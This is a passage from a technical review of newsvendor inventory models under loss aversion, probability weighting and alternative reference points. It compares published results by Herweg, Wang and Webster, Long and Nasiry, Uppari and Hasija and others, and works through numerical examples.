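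The terms of supply matter for a similar reason. Lee, Li and Yu (2014), in *The Loss-Averse Newsvendor Problem with Supply Options*, studied contracts under which the buyer pays a reservation fee for each unit in advance and the rest only for units that are needed. In their example, the selling price is 15, the full cost of a unit is 10, and demand follows a bell curve centred on 100 and cut off at 0 and 200. Loss aversion with λ at 5 reduces the order from 71 units to 30, or by 57%, when the buyer pays the full 10 in advance, and from 92 to 50, or by 46%, when only 6 is due in advance. The smaller fee reduces what the buyer can lose on each unit.

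### When running out of stock also costs money

Wang and Webster (2009), in *The loss-averse newsvendor problem*, added a penalty for unmet demand and found that a loss-averse buyer may then order more than the benchmark. The penalty b may stand for an emergency delivery or for customers who do not come back. With it, high demand can be as unwelcome as low demand. If demand x exceeds the order, profit is (p − c)q − b(x − q), which falls as x rises and reaches zero at

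k = q · [1 + (p − c)/b]

The buyer now loses money if demand is below d or above k. An extra unit makes the low-demand losses worse by c − s, as before, but it reduces the high-demand losses by p − c + b, because it earns its margin and avoids one penalty. The condition for the best order becomes

(p − c + b) − (p − s + b)F(q) − (λ − 1)(c − s)F(d) + (λ − 1)(p − c + b)[1 − F(k)] = 0

At the benchmark the first two terms again cancel. What remains is a contest between the two kinds of loss, and the buyer orders more than the benchmark if

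(p − c + b) · [1 − F(k)] > (c − s) · F(d)

with d and k calculated at the benchmark order. On the left is the chance of a loss from high demand times what an extra unit saves in that case. On the right is the chance of a loss from low demand times what an extra unit costs. Loss aversion does not appear in the comparison. It affects how far the order moves from the benchmark but not in which direction.

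Adding a penalty of 6 to the low-margin product in the running example raises the benchmark from 75 to 150. At that order, the buyer loses money if demand is below 112.5 or above 225. The left side of the comparison is 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 and the right side is 9 × 0.375 = 3.375. The buyer therefore still orders less than the benchmark, about 140 units when λ is 2.25.

A larger penalty would not reverse this. It makes shortages more painful, but it also raises the benchmark, which makes leftovers more likely. When demand is uniform starting at zero and leftovers are worthless, the inequality reduces to −b(p − c)²/p > (p − c)², which is impossible because the left side is negative and the right side positive. Herweg summarises Wang and Webster's result as under-ordering when the shortage cost is low and over-ordering when it is high, but whether over-ordering occurs also depends on the shape of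 demand. If demand for the low-margin product had the same mean of 150 but followed an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, over-ordering would begin at a penalty of about 67, more than five times the selling price.

A smaller penalty is enough if demand is usually predictable but sometimes surges. Suppose demand has an 80% chance of falling between 120 and 180, with every quantity in that range equally likely, and a 20% chance of being 400. The penalty is 6 and unsold units are worthless. The table shows the best orders at several prices and costs.

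| Price | Unit cost | Benchmark order | Order with λ = 2.25 | Profit in a surge, at the loss-averse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | 157.5 | 164.7 | −918 |
| 16 | 9 | 164.3 | 175.4 | −120 |
| 18 | 9 | 166.9 | 166.9 | +103 |
| 18 | 11 | 160.6 | 170.8 | −180 |

In the first row, the benchmark order of 157.5 breaks even at sales of about 118, so the buyer loses money only when demand surges. The buyer therefore orders more to reduce that loss.

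The other rows show the strange price effects that Wang and Webster report. When the price rises from 16 to 18, the loss-averse buyer cuts the order from about 175 to 167, although each sale now earns more. At the higher price, the margin on the units sold covers the penalties for unmet demand, so a surge in demand no longer causes a loss and the buyer doesn't need extra stock to avoid one. When the unit cost then rises from 9 to 11, a surge causes a loss again and the order goes up to about 171. A profit maximiser would order more after the price rise and less after the cost rise.

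Choi reached a similar conclusion about the shortage cost in simulations with normally distributed demand. As loss aversion increased, the order fell if the shortage cost was low and rose if it was high. According to *Coping with risk management and fill rate in the loss-averse newsvendor model*, greater loss aversion also lowers the fill rate (the share of demand that the buyer meets from stock) if there is no shortage cost, but raises it if the shortage cost is large enough.

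It is uncertain how often real buyers think this way. In the first row of the table, the buyer sells every unit in a surge and earns about 494 in cash. The day becomes a loss only after a charge of 1,412 for unserved customers. If the charge is a bill from an emergency supplier, the loss is clear. If it is an estimate of future sales that may never come, the buyer may well regard the day as a success, and the upper loss region then doesn't affect the order. In any case, the experiments that found that buyers order too much of low-margin products had no shortage penalty, so this mechanism can't explain that result.

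### Losses measured from what the order could have earned

Reference points other than zero profit are also plausible. Herweg used a theory by the economists Kőszegi and Rabin in which people measure results against their own rational expectations. The order and the demand distribution then determine the reference point, so the modeller does not have to pick one.

The buyer in this model compares the actual profit with every profit that the same order could have produced, each weighted by its probability. A comparison with a better result hurts in proportion to the gap. If demand is x, the buyer's utility is

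U(q, x) = π(q, x) − λ′ · ∫ max[π(q, z) − π(q, x), 0] f(z) dz

where z runs over all possible levels of demand and λ′ is the extra weight on losses. When λ′ is zero, the buyer maximises expected profit.

The weight λ′ is on a different scale from λ. Suppose the buyer also enjoys comparisons with worse results, and that these feelings count as much as money. Averaged over all possible results, each gap appears once as a gain and once as an equal loss. The gains therefore cancel an equal part of the losses and leave an extra weight of λ − 1, so λ′ = 1 corresponds to λ = 2. If the feelings count for less than money, the same λ implies a smaller λ′.

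Finding the best order takes one more step. Without a shortage penalty, an extra unit changes the gap between two results only if demand exceeds q in one and falls short of it in the other. The better result then improves by p − c and the worse one deteriorates by c − s, so the gap widens by p − s. The chance that the buyer experiences the worse result while comparing it with the better one is F(q)[1 − F(q)]. Adding this cost to the usual condition gives

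(p − c) − (p − s)F(q) − λ′(p − s)F(q)[1 − F(q)] = 0

and dividing by p − s gives

F(q) · [1 + λ′(1 − F(q))] = (p − c)/(p − s)

The right-hand side is the critical fractile. The bracket on the left is greater than 1 whenever λ′ is positive, so F(q) must be smaller than the fractile, and the order must be smaller than the benchmark. A larger order spreads out the possible profits, which exposes the buyer to more disappointment. An order equal to the lowest possible demand always sells out, so the buyer is never disappointed.

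When λ′ is 1, the best orders in the running example are 150 for the high-margin product and about 40 for the low-margin one. The next table compares them with the orders of a buyer who measures losses relative to zero profit, with λ′ taken as λ − 1.

| Loss aversion | High margin, losses from zero | High margin, losses from expectations | Low margin, losses from zero | Low margin, losses from expectations |
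|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 225 | 225 | 75 | 75 |
| λ = 1.5, λ′ = 0.5 | 218 | 190 | 59 | 53 |
| λ = 2, λ′ = 1 | 212 | 150 | 48 | 40 |

The two versions differ little for the low-margin product but a lot for the high-margin one. A buyer who orders 225 high-margin units loses money on less than a fifth of days but has unsold stock on three-quarters of them, and Herweg's buyer is disappointed whenever stock is left unsold.

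Low-margin orders still fall more as a share of the benchmark. In Herweg's example, a product sells for 1, costs 0.9 and has a salvage value of 0.1. With λ′ at only 0.4, the buyer orders less than 75% of the benchmark.

#### The limit on λ′

Herweg assumes that λ′ is at most 1. When λ′ is higher, people in Kőszegi and Rabin's theory can choose an option that is worse than another in every respect, because giving up the chance of a good result also removes the disappointment of missing it.

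If the supplier takes back every unsold unit at full cost, so that s = c, an extra unit carries no financial risk. Ordering 300 units then never earns less than ordering 150, and earns more whenever demand exceeds 150. Yet a buyer with λ′ = 2 would order only 150. In general, such a buyer orders the quantity q at which F(q) = 1/λ′, which is below the maximum demand whenever λ′ exceeds 1.

The limit also simplifies the mathematics by guaranteeing that utility has a single peak. Herweg shows that the main result holds without the limit. Every quantity that satisfies the condition for the best order is below the benchmark, whatever the value of λ′.

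Standard estimates of loss aversion do not clearly satisfy the restriction. If feelings about gains and losses count as much as money, the familiar λ of 2.25 gives λ′ = 1.25, which is over the limit, while the meta-analytic average of 1.955 is just inside it. Estimates of λ alone cannot settle whether the restriction holds, because they do not measure how much these feelings count relative to money.

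#### Prices, costs and discounts

When λ′ is at most 1, the left side of Herweg's condition rises with the order, and price and cost appear only in the critical fractile on the right. The order therefore rises with the selling price and the salvage value and falls with the unit cost, as the benchmark order does. With a unit cost of 3 and λ′ equal to 1, prices of 6, 12, 24 and 48 lead to orders of about 88, 150, 194 and 225. By contrast, the strongly risk-averse buyer with exponential utility ordered less as the price rose above 12.

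Herweg rightly presents these plausible effects as an advantage over expected utility theory. They are not a reason to prefer expectations to zero profit as the reference point, however, because the order also rises with price and falls with cost in the zero-profit version without a shortage penalty. A higher price raises the margin and lowers break-even sales, and both changes favour a larger order. Wang and Webster's odd price effects arise from the losses that shortages cause.

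In the model, the supplier would have to cut the unit cost by λ′(c − s)(p − c)/(p − s) to bring the buyer back to the benchmark. With λ′ at 1, the cut is 2.25 per unit for both products in the running example, which is a quarter of the cost of a low-margin unit but three-quarters of the cost of a high-margin one.

#### Shortage penalties and expectations

A shortage penalty complicates Herweg's model because profit is then highest when demand equals the order, and lower when demand is above or below it. The buyer is disappointed by shortages as well as surpluses, and a larger order reduces disappointment from shortages but increases disappointment from surpluses.

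Herweg proves that when demand is uniform, the buyer still orders less than the benchmark at any shortage penalty. With a penalty of 6 on the low-margin product, the benchmark is 150 and the buyer with λ′ at 1 orders about 127. Herweg shows numerically that the order can exceed the benchmark when demand is exponential, using a product that costs 990, sells for 1,000 and has a salvage value of 250. The margin is only 1%, so the example shows that over-ordering is possible but not that it is common. As in the zero-profit version, the degree of loss aversion affects the size of the deviation but not its direction. Herweg could not determine in general how prices and costs affect the order when there is a shortage penalty.

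#### Are expectations the right standard?

Herweg cites two 2011 experiments as support for treating expectations as the reference point. Neither experiment, one by Abeler and colleagues and one by Ericson and Fuster, involved ordering stock. Herweg also uses a version of the theory that assumes the buyer's expectations have adjusted to the order by the time demand becomes known. That is reasonable for a fashion retailer who waits months for the season to begin, but less obviously right for a student who orders on a computer and sees demand at once.

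The effect of loss aversion depends on what the buyer compares profit with. Herweg also considers a buyer who regrets any shortfall from the profit that ordering exactly what customers wanted would have earned. Expected utility is then (1 + λ′) times expected profit, minus a constant that does not depend on the order. The buyer therefore orders the benchmark quantity, which maximizes expected profit, however strong the regret.

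This result also clarifies one of the two explanations that Schweitzer and Cachon favoured, that buyers want to reduce the gap between the order and actual demand. They assume that a buyer's regret depends on the number of units by which the order misses demand, which draws orders towards the centre. This effect disappears if regret depends on the profit lost, as Herweg assumes. Regret of this kind can therefore explain the pattern only if buyers care more about the number of units than about the lost profit.

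### Why low-margin orders remain a puzzle

Without a shortage penalty, loss aversion lowers the order at every margin, whether the buyer measures losses from zero or from expectations. It can explain high-margin orders below 225, but not why students in the first experiment ordered about 134 at the low margin, since loss aversion would push those orders below 75.

Schweitzer and Cachon note an exception to their theorem, which assumes that value is linear for losses. The full version of prospect theory makes it convex, so when the buyer is already losing money, the cost of one more unsold unit may weigh less than the same amount would under the linear assumption. The buyer may then be willing to gamble on a larger order. The proof no longer holds, and for some demand distributions and parameters the order can exceed the benchmark.

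In the running example, this exception does not let the theory produce low-margin orders above 75, at least while the reference point is zero profit. If gains and losses have the same exponent, lowering it from 1 to 0.88 with λ at 1 reduces the best high-margin order from 225 to about 215 and the best low-margin order from 75 to about 73. Smaller exponents lower both orders further, and so do higher values of λ. Diminishing sensitivity makes the buyer more willing to risk large losses, but it also makes large gains less attractive, and here the second effect is stronger. Producing low-margin orders above 75 requires distorted probabilities or a different reference point, such as one based on mean demand.

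Loss aversion may still describe some buyers even if it doesn't describe the average buyer. Herweg cites a 2012 working paper in which Lau, Bearden and Hasija reported that orders in newsvendor experiments typically cluster around two values. Herweg conjectures that loss-averse buyers make up one of the clusters.

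## Probability weighting and the order quantity, from 2014

In the running example, with zero profit as the reference point, neither loss aversion nor diminishing sensitivity raises low-margin orders above the benchmark. The weighting function w is the next possible explanation for why they might exceed it. It affects the order even when the buyer values money linearly and cannot lose money, which is the simplest case to study.

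### The order condition when every outcome is a gain

Let demand lie between 900 and 1,200, close to the range in Schweitzer and Cachon's high-demand experiment. At a price of 12 and a unit cost of 3 or 9, any order in that range makes a profit. The buyer counts gains from zero and values each unit of money equally, so λ and δ have no effect. In cumulative prospect theory, the value of the order is then

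V(q) = ∫₀^∞ w(Pr[π(q, x) > y]) dy

It is easier to follow the calculation one unit at a time. Each unit ordered costs c − s for certain, once the buyer has allowed for its salvage value. The unit numbered x brings in p − s if demand exceeds x. This happens with probability 1 − F(x), which the buyer treats as w(1 − F(x)). Adding up all the units gives

V(q) = (p − s) · ∫₀^q w(1 − F(x)) dx − (c − s) · q

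The buyer should stop adding units when the weighted chance of selling one more just covers its cost:

w(1 − F(q)) = (c − s)/(p − s)

The right-hand side is 1 minus the critical fractile. If w leaves probabilities alone, the solution is the benchmark order.

At the high-margin benchmark of 1,125, an extra unit has a 25% chance of selling. The function that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for gains turns this into a weight of 0.291. The buyer therefore values the unit at about 3.49, which is more than its cost of 3, and orders more. At the low-margin benchmark of 975, an extra unit has a 75% chance of selling, but its weight is only 0.568. The buyer values it at 6.82, which is less than its cost of 9, and cuts the order until the last unit has a 93% chance of selling.

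The table gives the best orders at several unit costs. The last column uses another weighting function, w(P) = exp[−(−ln P)^α], from Prelec's *The Probability Weighting Function* (1998). Here α is 0.68, the average sensitivity to probability in the meta-analysis by Imai and colleagues.

| Unit cost | Critical fractile | Benchmark order | Order, 1992 function | Order, Prelec's function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
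| 1.20 | 0.90 | 1,170 | 1,191 | 1,190 |
| 3.00 | 0.75 | 1,125 | 1,145 | 1,140 |
| 4.80 | 0.60 | 1,080 | 1,062 | 1,076 |
| 6.00 | 0.50 | 1,050 | 1,006 | 1,033 |
| 9.00 | 0.25 | 975 | 922 | 944 |

At unit costs of 3 and 9, weighting moves predicted orders away from mean demand, the opposite of the pull-to-centre pattern. In the high-demand experiment, the benchmark without weighting is closer to the students' average orders than the 1992 function is, with errors of 32 and 47 units compared with 52 and 100.

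Weighting raises the order when w overweights the probability (c − s)/(p − s) and lowers it when w underweights that probability. The 1992 function switches from overweighting to underweighting at a probability of about 0.34, so the effect on the order changes direction at a critical fractile of about 0.66 rather than one half. This explains the row for a cost of 4.80, where a high-margin buyer orders less than the benchmark but more than mean demand, as in the pull-to-centre pattern. Weighting produces this pattern only in a narrow range of high margins and never at low margins.

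The condition also shows that probability weighting alone could explain the students' orders only if they underweighted small probabilities and overweighted large ones, the reverse of what most lottery experiments find. At their average high-margin order, an extra unit had a 36% chance of selling, and they would have to treat that chance as 25%. At their average low-margin order, they would have to treat a 59% chance as 75%.

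### Adding diminishing sensitivity and losses

A concave value function lowers the order at both margins, for the same reason that risk aversion does. If m is again the factor by which money matters more on days when the extra unit goes unsold, now averaged with decision weights, the condition becomes

w(1 − F(q)) = m(c − s)/[(p − c) + m(c − s)]

Since m is greater than 1 for a concave function, the right-hand side is larger than before, and the order is smaller.

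Concavity lowers the order for both products, while probability weighting raises the high-margin order and lowers the low-margin one. With an exponent of 0.88, the high-margin order falls from 1,145 to about 1,143, still well above the benchmark. The low-margin order stays at about 922, a fraction of a unit lower than with linear value. Stronger concavity could eventually bring the high-margin order below the benchmark, but it would also lower the low-margin order further.

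This rules out low-margin orders above the benchmark if the buyer measures gains from zero and cannot lose money, the value function is linear or concave for gains, and w underweights the probability (c − s)/(p − s). The result does not depend on the exact parameter values.

The original demand range of 0 to 300 adds losses, and with them the weighting function for losses. With linear value, the condition is

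w⁺(1 − F(q)) = [(c − s)/(p − s)] · [w⁺(1 − F(d)) + λ · w⁻(F(d))]

where d is again the break-even level of sales. An additional unit makes the result worse by c − s both on days of small gains and on days of losses, and the second bracket adds up the weights on those days. The next table uses the 1992 weighting functions.

| Buyer | High-margin order | Low-margin order |
|---|---|---|
| Profit maximiser | 225 | 75 |
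| Loss aversion only, λ = 2.25 | 209 | 44 |
| Weighting only | 259 | 43 |
| Loss aversion and weighting | 224 | 17 |
| Average in the first experiment | 177 | 134 |

At the high margin, loss aversion alone moves the order in the right direction, below the benchmark, but probability weighting almost cancels this effect and leaves the order only about one unit below. At the low margin, both effects reduce the order, and the buyer orders hardly any stock.

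Even with weighting included, no single value of λ matches both of the students' averages. λ would have to be about 4 for the high-margin average and about 0.25 for the low-margin one. Without weighting, and with an exponent of 0.88, the values were about 3.8 and 0.17, so weighting hardly narrows the gap.

### Nagarajan and Shechter's argument

Schweitzer and Cachon had tested prospect theory without its probability weighting function, which left open whether weighting could explain the orders. Nagarajan and Shechter (2014) examined this question in *Prospect Theory and the Newsvendor Problem*. According to Uppari and Hasija (2019), in *Modeling Newsvendor Behavior*, Nagarajan and Shechter included nonlinear weighting and found that Schweitzer and Cachon's conclusion did not change.

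The order condition explains why, because at the margins in the experiments, standard weighting moves both predicted orders further from those the students placed. The negative result therefore looks sound for buyers who count gains from zero.

Zhao and Geng (2015), in *A Note on "Prospect Theory and the Newsvendor Problem"*, replied that Nagarajan and Shechter had examined only a special case of prospect theory, and that the general theory may predict buyers' preferences well. In *Prospect Theory Explains Newsvendor Behavior*, Long and Nasiry attributed Nagarajan and Shechter's result to the assumption that buyers take a payoff of zero as their reference point.

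If the buyer's reference point makes some positive profits count as losses, the argument that concavity and weighting both lower the low-margin order no longer applies. The shape of w determines whether weighting raises or lowers the order at each margin. Overweighting every probability would raise orders for both products, and underweighting every probability would lower both. Only a function that underweights small probabilities and overweights large ones could produce the pull-to-centre pattern on its own, and standard estimates do not have that shape.

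Changing the reference point is therefore the easier way to defend the theory, because it doesn't require a weighting function that contradicts the lottery evidence. Uppari and Hasija's models use reference points such as mean demand and leave out probability weighting. They report a numerical analysis suggesting that including weighting would not change their findings.

At least one experiment has found orders farther from mean demand than the optimal quantity. Surti, Celani and Gajpal (2020), in *The newsvendor problem*, report that people ordered more than the optimal quantity when a leftover unit cost less than a lost sale, and less when it cost more. Probability weighting predicts the same directions at clearly high and low margins. They argue instead that the relative costs lead buyers to see the first situation as one of losses, where they seek risk, and the second as one of gains,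 where they avoid it. Both explanations fit the direction of the orders, so the orders alone are not enough to choose between them. The result also contrasts with the 24 papers in Zhang and Siemsen's meta-analysis, where the pull towards mean demand was very stable, so it is weak evidence about how most people order.

### Pessimistic weighting when the buyer does not know the odds

The order condition assumes a buyer who values money linearly and whose attitude to risk is captured entirely by w. This buyer comes from a theory that Yaari proposed in 1987. Economists call it dual utility theory because expected utility does the reverse, leaving probabilities unchanged and allowing the value of money to be nonlinear. Yaari's theory applies a single weighting function to all outcomes and has no reference point, so the order condition holds even if the buyer might lose money.

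In this theory, a risk-averse buyer is pessimistic, giving extra weight to the worst outcomes and less to the best. This buyer underweights every chance of doing well, large or small. When the buyer knows the demand distribution, the condition gives an order below the benchmark at every margin, and more pessimism lowers the order further.

That changes if the buyer knows only the mean and standard deviation of demand. For this case, Scarf (1958) worked out the order quantity that gives the highest expected profit under the least favourable distribution with that mean and standard deviation. Li, Mao and Valimoradi (2025), in *Reconciling Risk-Aversion Paradoxes in the Distribution-Free Newsvendor Problem*, extended Scarf's rule to pessimistic buyers. They found that a more risk-averse buyer may order more when a unit costs little relative to its selling price, but orders less when it costs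 a lot.

Under one of their preferences, the buyer gives the worse half of the possible results a weight of 1 + a and the better half a weight of 1 − a. When a is zero, the buyer is risk neutral, and when a is 1, only the worse half counts. The table applies this rule to the high-margin product in the running example. Demand has a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of about 86.6. The buyer knows either that demand is uniform between 0 and 300 or only its mean and standard deviation.

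| Pessimism, a | Order when the buyer knows the distribution | Order when the buyer knows only mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 225 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 217 | 205 |
| 1/3 | 188 | 208 |
| 0.6 | 141 | 145 |
| 1 | 113 | 128 |

The order falls steadily in the middle column. In the right-hand column, it rises from 200 to 208, hardly changes until a reaches 0.5, then drops abruptly to 150 and keeps falling.

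The order quantity rises because the least favourable distribution depends on the buyer's preferences. For a risk-neutral buyer, demand in that distribution is 100 on three-quarters of days and 300 on the rest. For a buyer with a = 1/3, it is about 68 on half of days, 162 on an eighth and 255 on the remaining three-eighths. The bad days are worse, which hurts this buyer most, but very good days must be more common to keep average demand at 150. When a unit costs only a quarter of its selling price, holding more stock for those days is worthwhile.

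This reasoning doesn't carry over to products that cost a lot relative to their price. Under the preference in the table, more pessimism never raises the order once a unit costs at least half its price. The low-margin product in the running example, which costs 9 a unit, is an extreme case. If demand is zero on a quarter of days and 200 on the rest, it has the same mean and standard deviation as the uniform distribution, but each unit ordered brings in at most 9 on average. A risk-neutral buyer therefore can't expect to gain from any order, and a buyer with any pessimism orders nothing.

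Li and colleagues wanted to resolve a conflict between two earlier models for buyers with the same limited information. In Natarajan and colleagues' 2011 model, the buyer considers only the average of the worst outcomes, and greater risk aversion always lowers the order. In Han and colleagues' 2014 model, the buyer considers mean profit minus a multiple of its standard deviation, and greater risk aversion can raise the order when the product is expensive. Li and colleagues attribute this odd result to the standard deviation, which counts unexpectedly high profit as risk. A buyer who uses it can therefore reject an option that is at least as good as the alternative in every event. When they replaced it with the average distance from the median, which gives the preference in the table, orders for expensive products fell as risk aversion rose.

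These models describe careful buyers with little information, so they cannot explain the original experiments. Schweitzer and Cachon's students knew the full demand distribution and ordered an average of 134 low-margin units, not zero. The models also leave out the overweighting of small chances of success that produced the larger high-margin orders in the earlier calculations.

Jin, Laeven and den Hertog (2025), in *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities*, developed a method that can include this overweighting, even when the buyer doubts the stated probabilities. They use rank-dependent utility, which Quiggin proposed in 1982 and which combines a utility function with a weighting function applied to ranked outcomes. The ranking causes no difficulty in the basic newsvendor problem, because higher demand never lowers profit. With a shortage penalty, however,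 the ranking depends on the quantity ordered.

Jin and colleagues give a newsvendor example with a price of 6, a unit cost of 4, a salvage value of 2 and a shortage penalty of 4. Demand is 4, 8 or 10. If the buyer orders 8 units, profit is 16 when demand is 8 and only 8 when demand is 10. If the buyer orders 10, those profits become 12 and 20. Demand of 8 is now the second-best outcome instead of the best, so its decision weight changes. A formula that works for one order quantity may therefore not work for another. Jin and colleagues rewrite the problem so that standard optimisation software can solve it without ranking the outcomes first.

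The buyer in the newsvendor example considers only the average of the worst outcomes and does not overweight small probabilities. A buyer who counts the worst 60% of outcomes and trusts the stated probabilities of 37.5%, 37.5% and 25% orders 9 units. A buyer with strong enough doubts about those probabilities orders 7, which guarantees a profit of at least 2 at any of the three levels of demand. The example therefore illustrates caution under uncertainty more than the probability weighting that psychologists have measured.

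### Does measured weighting reflect attitudes to risk?

Every order calculated with the 1992 function rests on the assumption that people weight probabilities the same way when ordering stock as they do in lotteries. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, gives a reason to doubt this. In five experiments, participants stated how much they valued lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and what Oprea called their mirrors. The mirror of that lottery pays 10% of $25, so it is worth $2.50 for certain, but its description is as roundabout as the lottery's.

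A mirror carries no risk, so attitudes to risk should not affect its value. Yet participants valued mirrors and lotteries almost identically, according to the blog Data Colada. In the mirrors, they appeared to give too much weight to small percentages and too little to large ones, even though these percentages were not probabilities. Oprea also found apparent loss aversion in tasks where nobody could lose money. Participants who showed these patterns most strongly in the mirrors also tended to show them in the lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what researchers attribute to risk preferences comes from the difficulty of working out what a complicated option is worth.

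Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu challenged this in 2025. They excluded the participants who had made at least one mistake in the training questions, about 75% of the total, and the pattern in the mirrors seemed to disappear from the median valuations of the rest. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that this result depends on using the median and argued that the median is a poor summary of these data. In the same smaller group, the pattern remains in the mean, and statistical tests that do not rely on the mean still detect it.

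Both findings can be correct. A pattern could appear in the mean but not in the median because a minority value the mirrors badly while the typical participant values them correctly. Comparing means with medians cannot settle the harder question of how to treat the 75% who made a mistake. If the instructions confused them, their answers are weak evidence of how people evaluate options they understand. But if such options are simply difficult to evaluate, excluding these participants removes much of the behaviour that Oprea wanted to study.

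In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea denies having rejected prospect theory in favour of complexity. Oprea writes that prospect theory has always been a description of behaviour, and that researchers have long been unsure exactly what it describes. On this view, the weighting function could still predict choices between lotteries even if it does not measure a taste for risk.

The distinction matters for orders because a stable attitude to risk should carry over from lotteries to ordering, whereas a response to difficulty may change with the task. A lottery with one prize is much easier to evaluate than an order with 300 possible levels of demand. Someone who finds a lottery hard may react too little to its probability, overvaluing small chances and undervaluing large ones. The same person may find an order hard and react too little to the margin, which would keep orders close to the centre. The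 same tendency would then look like standard probability weighting in lotteries and the pull-to-centre pattern in orders, even though putting the measured weights into the order condition predicts the opposite pattern. This is only a conjecture, but one could test it by comparing ordinary orders with an equally complicated ordering task in which every quantity has a certain payoff.

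## Moving the reference point, 2014 to 2017

An experiment by Schweitzer and Cachon turned operations researchers against prospect theory. They used zero profit as the reference point, and Nagarajan and Shechter did the same when they defended the negative result in 2014. But students in the experiment could not break even or lose money. A student who ordered 1,050 units earned between 7,662 and 9,450 francs in a round at a unit cost of 3, and between 1,362 and 3,150 at a unit cost of 9.

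Someone who makes 3,150 in a good round seems unlikely to treat a round that brings in 1,362 as a gain of 1,362. Zero is still a reasonable candidate for the reference point because it is the status quo. Students arrive with nothing, and any profit can only add to their pay. But by the tenth order in a series, students have other standards to compare their profit with, and which one they use is an empirical question.

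### Between the best and the worst profit

In *Prospect Theory Explains Newsvendor Behavior*, Long and Nasiry replaced the reference point of zero with one based on the payoffs that stand out to the buyer. Every order has a best possible profit, when everything sells, and a worst possible profit, when demand is at its minimum. The reference point is a weighted average of the two, with weight β on the best. Uppari and Hasija interpret β as optimism, so a buyer with a high β expects a high profit and is easily disappointed.

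When demand starts at zero and unsold units are worthless, an order of q units earns at best (p − c)q and at worst −cq. The reference point is therefore

R(q) = β · (p − c)q − (1 − β) · cq = βpq − cq

With an order of 200 units, β = 0.5 and a unit cost of 3, the best profit is 1,800, the worst is −600 and the reference point is 600, which the buyer reaches by selling 100 units. At a unit cost of 9, the best profit is 600, the worst is −1,800 and the reference point is −600, which the buyer also reaches by selling 100 units. Whatever the unit cost, the buyer feels a loss when selling less than a share β of the order and a gain when selling more.

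The unit cost has dropped out because it lowers profit and the reference point by the same amount. If gains and losses were all that mattered, the buyer would order the same quantity at any cost. Long and Nasiry therefore let the buyer care about expected profit as well, with weight η. With linear value and true probabilities, the value of an order is η times expected profit, plus the average distance of profit from the reference point, minus (λ − 1) times the average shortfall below it. One more unit changes nothing at the best order, so

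η · [(p − c) − pF(q)] + p · [1 − β − F(q)] − (λ − 1) · pβF(βq) = 0

The first bracket is the usual effect on expected profit. The second is the effect on the average distance from the reference point, which rises by βp − c with each unit. The last term is the extra pain when demand falls short of βq. If demand is uniform from zero, F(βq) equals βF(q), and dividing by p gives

F(q) = [η(p − c)/p + 1 − β]/[η + 1 + (λ − 1)β²]

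With η = 1, β = 0.5 and λ = 2.25, the denominator is 2.3125. The numerator is 1.25 for the high-margin product and 0.75 for the low-margin one, so the predicted orders are about 162 and 97. Both lie between mean demand and the benchmark. Raising all demand by 900 units raises both predictions by 900, to 1,062 and 997, so they still lie between the mean and the benchmark even though nobody can lose money in this range. The students' average orders were about 1,093 and 1,022.

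The order is a weighted average of two quantities. The first maximises the gain-loss part alone and satisfies F(q) = (1 − β)/[1 + (λ − 1)β²], which gives about 114 units here at every unit cost. The second is the benchmark, which maximises expected profit and varies with the unit cost (225 or 75 units in the two cases here). The weight is 1 + (λ − 1)β² on the 114 units and η on the benchmark. The buyer's order therefore moves from the benchmark towards 114, not towards mean demand. At a unit cost of 6.50, the benchmark is 137.5 and this buyer orders about 124, which is further from mean demand. Orders exceed the benchmark only when the unit cost is above about 62% of the price.

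The low-margin result depends on the reference point falling as the order grows. Each additional unit changes the reference point by βp − c, which is an increase of 3 for the high-margin product and a decrease of 3 for the low-margin product. Ordering more of the low-margin product therefore makes any given result look better. At 200 units, the reference point is a loss of 600, so a loss of 500 counts as a gain of 100. People may sometimes console themselves this way afterwards, but it is a strange reason to order more.

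Uppari and Hasija object that Long and Nasiry's reference point is "neither theoretically motivated nor empirically validated". They also point out that Schweitzer and Cachon, and Nagarajan and Shechter, tested the traditional theory, in which the reference point is a fixed sum whatever order the buyer is considering. Long and Nasiry's reference point moves with the order, so their result does not refute the earlier claims about the traditional theory. Uppari and Hasija are right about this, though a reader who wants to know why people order as they do may care little which version is called prospect theory.

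### Comparing each order with mean demand

Uppari and Hasija proposed another reference point, the profit from ordering mean demand. For each level of demand, the buyer compares the profit from the order under consideration with the profit from ordering 150 units, the mean. The reference point therefore varies with demand but not with the order. Uppari and Hasija took this method from the economist Robert Sugden, who proposed in 2003 that people measure gains and losses relative to another risky option, event by event.

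They chose mean demand because experimenters describe the task in terms of demand. Instructions usually give the lowest and highest demand, and the student has to work out profits from them. The two ends of the range are prominent, but few people would think either is a sensible order when the task is to balance ordering too much against ordering too little, so the midpoint is the natural alternative.

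Suppose the buyer considers 200 high-margin units instead of 150. The 50 extra units cost 150.

- If demand is 150 or less, none of the extra units sells, and the buyer is 150 worse off than with the reference order.
- If demand is between 150 and 162.5, some of them sell but bring in less than 150, so the buyer still feels a loss.
- If demand is between 162.5 and 200, the extra sales more than cover the extra cost, and the difference counts as a gain.
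- If demand is 200 or more, all the extra units sell and the gain is 450.

In general, for an order above mean demand μ, the comparison breaks even at

k = μ + (c − s)(q − μ)/(p − s)

An extra unit adds c − s to every loss below k. With linear value and true probabilities, the best order satisfies

(p − c) − (p − s)F(q) − (λ − 1)(c − s)F(k) = 0

The same condition holds for a buyer who measures losses from zero profit, but with the break-even level d in place of k. Since k is above mean demand, losses are more common and loss aversion lowers the order further. At an order of 225, the buyer in the running example loses money 18.75% of the time but does worse than with 150 units 56.25% of the time.

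The low-margin product shows why the choice of reference point matters. An order of 100 units instead of 150 saves 450 in purchases. If demand is 100 or less, the buyer keeps the whole saving. As demand rises above 100, lost sales eat into it, and from 137.5 onwards the smaller order does worse than the reference order. At a demand of 150 or more it does worse by 150. For an order below mean demand, the break-even point is

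k = q + (c − s)(μ − q)/(p − s)

and the losses lie above it. An extra unit now reduces those losses by its margin, so the condition becomes

(p − c) − (p − s)F(q) + (λ − 1)(p − c)[1 − F(k)] = 0

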